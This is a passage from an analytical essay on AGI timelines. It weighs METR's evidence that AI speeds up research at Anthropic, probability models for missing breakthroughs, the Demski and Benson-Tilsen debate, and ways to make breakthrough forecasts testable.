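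The timing gives this explanation some support. Anthropic's faster pace dates from October 2025, but in that quarter its contributors were merging only 2.5 times as much code as before. By Kwa's method, that would have made research about 1.3 times as fast, which is too little to double overall progress. METR accepts that other causes mattered a great deal at that stage. If AI now accounts for 80% of the acceleration, its contribution must have grown as the other causes faded, while the overall pace stayed roughly steady. That is possible, but a lasting improvement in training would be simpler. METR may have an answer in the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

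Public evidence suggests that AI helps research through many small gains. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now try far more of them. If most of these experiments fail but a few bring gains of a percent or two, progress speeds up without any one discovery standing out.

The code figures also suggest that AI passed a threshold of usefulness. Output rose sharply at both Anthropic and OpenAI between late 2025 and early 2026, although the two companies use different models. Gradual improvement in AI could cause a jump like this. Suppose a task takes an engineer four hours, checking an AI's attempt takes one hour, and the engineer has to do the whole task by hand if the attempt fails. If the AI succeeds 25% of the time, the engineer saves nothing on average. At 50% the average time falls to three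 hours, and at 90% to 1.4 hours. Engineers are therefore better off ignoring the AI until its success rate passes 25%, after which they have a growing reason to hand over everything they can.

This resembles the version of the breakthrough argument in which a slight gain crosses a threshold, but the threshold here is lower. AI became worth using for whole tasks, but it is still far from able to sustain its own progress. OpenAI's experience also suggests that faster coding is not enough by itself. Its Codex engineers had the same surge in output, yet nostalgebraist finds no second doubling in the company's scores.

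The public record fits a gradual rise in coding ability that became very useful around the beginning of 2026, probably on top of an earlier improvement in training. It contains no sign that a single small discovery set off the rest. The redactions make this conclusion less certain, because if a new method had made a large difference, Anthropic would want to hide it from competitors.

### Has the feedback become self-sustaining?

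A company can progress twice as fast as before without continuing to speed up. Self-sustaining feedback would keep speeding up its progress without more staff, chips or other outside help. No public data shows this happening yet.

Anthropic's computing power and staff kept growing throughout the period. Kwa writes that computation is tripling every year, which by itself raises research input about 1.6 times a year under Greenblatt's formula. If the doubled pace of progress was steady, this growth and the increasing help from AI were together just keeping up with the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, progress would start to slow if Anthropic stopped hiring and buying chips.

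METR's account is also mainly about AI helping people. Staff described early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of model training, but people still led almost three-quarters of the research in August. As long as people lead most of the research, the hours they have will limit how much more it can speed up.

Cotra warns that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, with faster research soon producing AI that speeds up research still more. The rapid growth in Claude's share of the work makes such compounding plausible, and it would appear in the capability scores fairly soon. If Anthropic's pace rose to three or four times the old rate while its staff and computation grew no faster than before, that would be much stronger evidence of self-sustaining feedback than the doubling is.

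## How should a possible breakthrough change a forecast?

The possibility of a breakthrough should widen a forecast in both directions, because the new idea could be either a shortcut to AGI or a requirement for it. Suppose steady trends would bring AGI between four and eight years from now, and each year there is a 10% chance that someone finds the idea. If the idea would bring AGI at once, the chance of AGI within three years rises from almost zero to 27%. If AGI can't happen without the idea, there is a 43% chance that no one will have found it after eight years.

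The claim that current AI lacks something general intelligence needs is, by itself, a reason to expect AGI later, because it describes a requirement. People who expect a breakthrough to bring AGI soon usually start from this claim, but they usually think of the breakthrough as a shortcut.

Some published forecasts are as wide as this suggests. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Toby Ord gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive 3 to 100 years from then, with a median of 2038. He means AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. Even Kokotajlo, whose timelines were among the shortest, had an 80% range at the time from 2027 to after 2050 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

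Ord gives such a wide range mainly because well-informed experts disagree. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he adds that nobody knows whether AI research is mostly "hill climbing", in which researchers make small changes and keep whatever works, or depends on rare creative ideas.

### How long it takes to find an idea

The 27% chance of finding the idea within three years comes from treating discovery as a random event with, for illustration, a 10% chance each year. The chance of three years without it is then 0.9³, or 73%, and the median wait is 6.6 years. If Sutskever's range of five to twenty years is read as a median wait, the chance would be between 3% and 13% a year.

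If AGI needs several ideas and researchers can only look for each one after finding the last, the wait grows quickly. Let λ be the rate of discovery, which is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 a year. The chance of finding three ideas within t years is

1 − e^(−λt) × (1 + λt + (λt)²/2)

| Ideas still missing | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years | Median wait | Chance within 3 years if AI triples the rate of search |
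|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | 65% | 6.6 years | 61% |
| Two | 4% | 28% | 16 years | 25% |
| Three | 0.4% | 9% | 25 years | 7% |

If researchers could look for all three ideas at once, the chance of finding them within three years would still be only 0.27³, or 2%. Someone who thinks one, two or three missing ideas are equally likely should put the chance of finding them all within three years at about 11%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that only one is missing.

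Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of AI, suggests a model of this kind in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He would mix the curves for different numbers of ideas, then stretch the result according to how many people do original AI research. His own forecast, which he describes as little more than a guess, is a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years, with a median date of about 2075.

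The chance per year should also fall the longer the search goes without success. Tom Davidson built a forecast on this principle in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, and Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the method. The forecaster treats each year as one attempt to build AGI, with an unknown chance of success. They first guess that chance from the record of other ambitious technologies, then lower it after each year without AGI.

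Someone who gives a breakthrough a 10% chance each year should lower that estimate if ten years pass without one, but how far depends on how firm the estimate was. If it carried the weight of one success in 10 yearly attempts, it should fall to one in 20, or 5% a year. The chance of a breakthrough in the next three years would then be 14% instead of 27%. If it carried the weight of 10 successes in 100 attempts, it should fall only to 10 in 110, or about 9% a year.

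The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted each calendar year as an attempt, and 15% when he counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of training computation. By design, the method excludes evidence of how capable AI has become. It is a reasonable baseline when nothing is known about an idea, but a poor guide once there is direct evidence of progress.

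### Combining the trend with the breakthrough

A forecaster who is unsure whether AGI needs a new idea can estimate the chance of AGI in each case and then combine the estimates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods are enough, and a 60% chance of AGI within three years if they are. If AGI needs one new idea, that chance falls to 27%. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.27, or about 44%. These inputs are also illustrative, and the table shows how the result changes when one of them does.

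| Change | Chance of AGI within 3 years |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Current methods have an 80% chance of being enough | 53% |
| The trend gives 30% instead of 60% | 29% |
| AGI needs three ideas in sequence instead of one | 30% |
| AI triples the rate of search | 61% |
| The new idea takes a year to turn into AGI | 40% |
| The idea would also bring AGI at once if current methods were enough | 49% |

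In the starting case, more than two-thirds of the 44% comes from the possibility that AGI needs no breakthrough. Someone can therefore expect AGI soon even if they doubt a breakthrough is near.

The 60% figure comes from extending measured trends, so it is the one that evidence can improve most. But those trends may cover the wrong kind of work. In early 2026 Redwood Research expected AI to reach time horizons of years to decades, at 50% reliability, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. An AI could reach such horizons and still lack an idea that AGI needs. Wiblin (2026) counts the gap between tidy tasks and messy real-world work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

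The odds that current methods are enough are harder to estimate, but they should change as developers keep scaling. If larger models begin to learn from few examples without any new method, the odds should rise. Ord suggests that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may need a conceptual breakthrough. According to The AI Corner, Hassabis puts the chance that the remaining gaps need new ideas at 50/50, which matches the example, but his figure is a judgement too.

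Researchers can partly measure how much AI speeds up the search for the missing idea. METR's estimate for Anthropic is relevant, but it covers progress on well-specified tasks, which may have little to do with finding a new kind of learning algorithm. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* includes a scenario in which language models can't become AGI but can automate research on language models. That research would then be much faster, but the search might hardly speed up.

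A forecast of AGI through a breakthrough depends heavily on how many ideas are missing and how likely each is to be found in a given year, and these are the inputs with the least evidence.

### Demski and Benson-Tilsen

In 2025, Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, another researcher concerned with AI risk, debated these missing numbers in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* At the start, Demski gave about a 50% chance that AI capable of rapid, open-ended self-improvement would exist by 2029. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the leading companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030.

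They agreed that the AI of the time did badly on new kinds of problem and needed far more data than people. Benson-Tilsen thought this showed it couldn't form ideas for itself. A child works out what a chair is and later learns the word, while a language model mostly picks up the idea from what people have written. He thought AI would need several deep new algorithms to do what the child does. Models couldn't simply learn these algorithms from human writing, because people write down their conclusions and leave out nearly all the failed attempts and half-formed thoughts that led to them.

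Demski thought that AI was already slightly creative and would become more so. He cited an experiment in which a language model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only attached a label to something it already knew. Demski also pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained models to about the level of GPT-2 on roughly as much language as a person encounters. He argued that if a small effort could achieve that, a large one might remove much of AI's need for data.

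He also argued that AI might not need much creativity to start an intelligence explosion. Researchers have published many ideas that nobody has had time to combine or test properly. If AI cut the work of building a complicated system from 30 years to a few weeks, people could try all of these ideas. Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI would speed up research, but doubted that it would more than double the pace of the research that matters. He argued that most people never have a deep new idea, and that ten times as much free time wouldn't give them ten such ideas.

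In the arrival model's terms, Demski expected AI to raise the rate of search a great deal, while Benson-Tilsen expected only a small increase. Benson-Tilsen also asked why Demski's chance of AGI fell so sharply after about 2030 instead of staying the same every year, like the chance of drawing a winner from an urn in which 10% of the balls are winners. Demski answered that progress would slow because spending on computation can't keep growing at its current rate beyond about 2030, and that failure to reach AGI by then would be evidence against current methods.

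Demski lowered his estimate from 50% to about 30% during the exchange, when he tried to describe the next few years step by step. Companies had made a major change to their training methods about once every two years, first with training on human feedback and then with reasoning models. At that rate, there would be time for only one or two more before AI sped up the research. Either those would have to be enough, or scaling would have to succeed before the money ran out.

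Benson-Tilsen wanted evidence that someone had already shown the core elements of general intelligence working. He thought that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't produce many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find interesting, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data.

Demski had complained that AI's proofs of new theorems usually contained a basic logical error, but he suspected that better training would fix this. The mathematical results of 2026 support him on this point, since AI has now proved hundreds of open conjectures. But in his list, Benson-Tilsen asks for new concepts rather than proofs, and AI still needs far more data than people do. The results should therefore move a neutral reader towards Demski's view, but they don't settle whether AI can find the kind of idea that Benson-Tilsen thinks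 is missing.

### Counting the breakthroughs that remain

In an interview with Big Technology, Hassabis said that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs" and suggested continual learning, better memory and more efficient context windows, which hold the text a model can work with at one time. In the arrival model, the three-year chance is 27% if one breakthrough is needed and 4% if two are, so even this narrow range leaves the forecast very uncertain.

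Demis Hassabis's list of what AGI still needs has also changed. In January 2025 he named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*. By December he was naming continual learning and world models (an AI's internal picture of how the world works). Some of the change may reflect real progress, and some may only be different wording. But if new items keep appearing as old ones drop off, the length of the list is a poor measure of how much progress is still needed.

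Ord describes a similar pattern with benchmarks, where AI masters one and people then notice another layer of ability beyond it. There may be one more layer or ten. Forecasters can only count the missing abilities they have noticed, so their counts will tend to be too low.

It is also unclear what counts as one breakthrough. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of self-play, which AlphaZero used to learn board games. Children's play is much richer, so an AI might need several more ideas to learn from play as children do, even if one counts self-play as a breakthrough already made. "Continual learning" could likewise be one idea or many.

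The Median Group, a research group, tried a more systematic approach in *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, which bases its forecast on the accumulation of fundamental insights. Such a model can use the rate of past insights, but it still requires an assumption about what share of the necessary insights people already have, and there is no good way to measure that.

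Counting missing ideas can also make AGI seem further away than it is. In the Demski exchange, a participant compared fixing AI's shortcomings to whack-a-mole, because a new one appears whenever one is fixed. Demski replied that AI developers can fail as often as they like and try again, and that they don't have to fix every shortcoming themselves if AI becomes good enough to take over the work. Someone who correctly counts five missing ideas may therefore still expect too long a wait, if AI finds the last four.

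### Would there be any warning?

If AI crosses a threshold through gradual progress, people can anticipate it by tracking the right quantity, as with the speed and range of aeroplanes before 1919. For AI, the right quantity might be the share of research that it leads. A completely new idea may come without such warning. The first sign could be a surprisingly good result in a small experiment, which outsiders might never hear about.

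Companies have good reasons to keep such a breakthrough secret, as Anthropic already does with its most valuable methods. Ord can't rule out that a company has already made an explosive advance in secret, though he thinks it unlikely.

In the arrival model, secrecy can raise the forecast. Suppose the chance of discovery is 10% a year and a company would hide the idea for one year. If nobody has announced it, there is a 10% chance that someone has already found it. The chance that someone will have found it three years from now is then 34%, compared with 27% if a discovery would be announced immediately.

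Releasing a product makes a discovery harder to keep secret, as DeepSeek's quick follow-up to OpenAI's first reasoning model showed. But a company that used a discovery only in its own research would give competitors far fewer clues.

Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect sudden jumps as well as project existing trends. They want AI companies to use a standard measure of how much of their research AI has automated, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. Companies may be reluctant to do this alone, because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators. Such monitoring would probably give better warning of a threshold that AI approaches gradually than of a new idea, but it could reveal faster progress after a new idea.

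### Making the argument testable

Someone could have claimed in 1956 that one idea might change everything, and could make the same claim every year until AGI arrives. The claim may be true, but by itself it is no reason to expect AGI in any particular year.

A forecast that gives a yearly probability of a breakthrough is still hard to test, because ten years without one is only weak evidence against it. If the chance is 10% a year, there is a 35% chance of no breakthrough in ten years, and it takes 28 years for the chance of none to fall to 5%. Someone who starts out undecided between a 10% and a 1% chance per year should, after ten years without a breakthrough, lower their confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to 28%.

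A better test specifies the missing ability and what AI would do after gaining it. Benson-Tilsen's figure of 300 times less training data is a good example, because it would be clear if a developer had achieved it. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow and a fast path to AGI and looks for early signs that would distinguish them.

The test also has to specify how performance will be measured. One reader of the Demski exchange said that a time horizon of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change their mind about short timelines. Within a year, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. But the reader had not said which tasks were realistic enough or how often the AI had to succeed, so people could still disagree about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had passed the test.

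To test whether a breakthrough would start self-reinforcing progress, a forecast needs to predict more than a large one-time gain. It might predict that by the end of 2029 a developer will match today's best models with 300 times less data, and that its progress will then keep accelerating for at least a year without faster growth in chips or staff. If nobody made the discovery by then, the predicted date would be wrong. If someone made it but progress soon returned to its old rate, the discovery would have been valuable but would not have started self-reinforcing progress.
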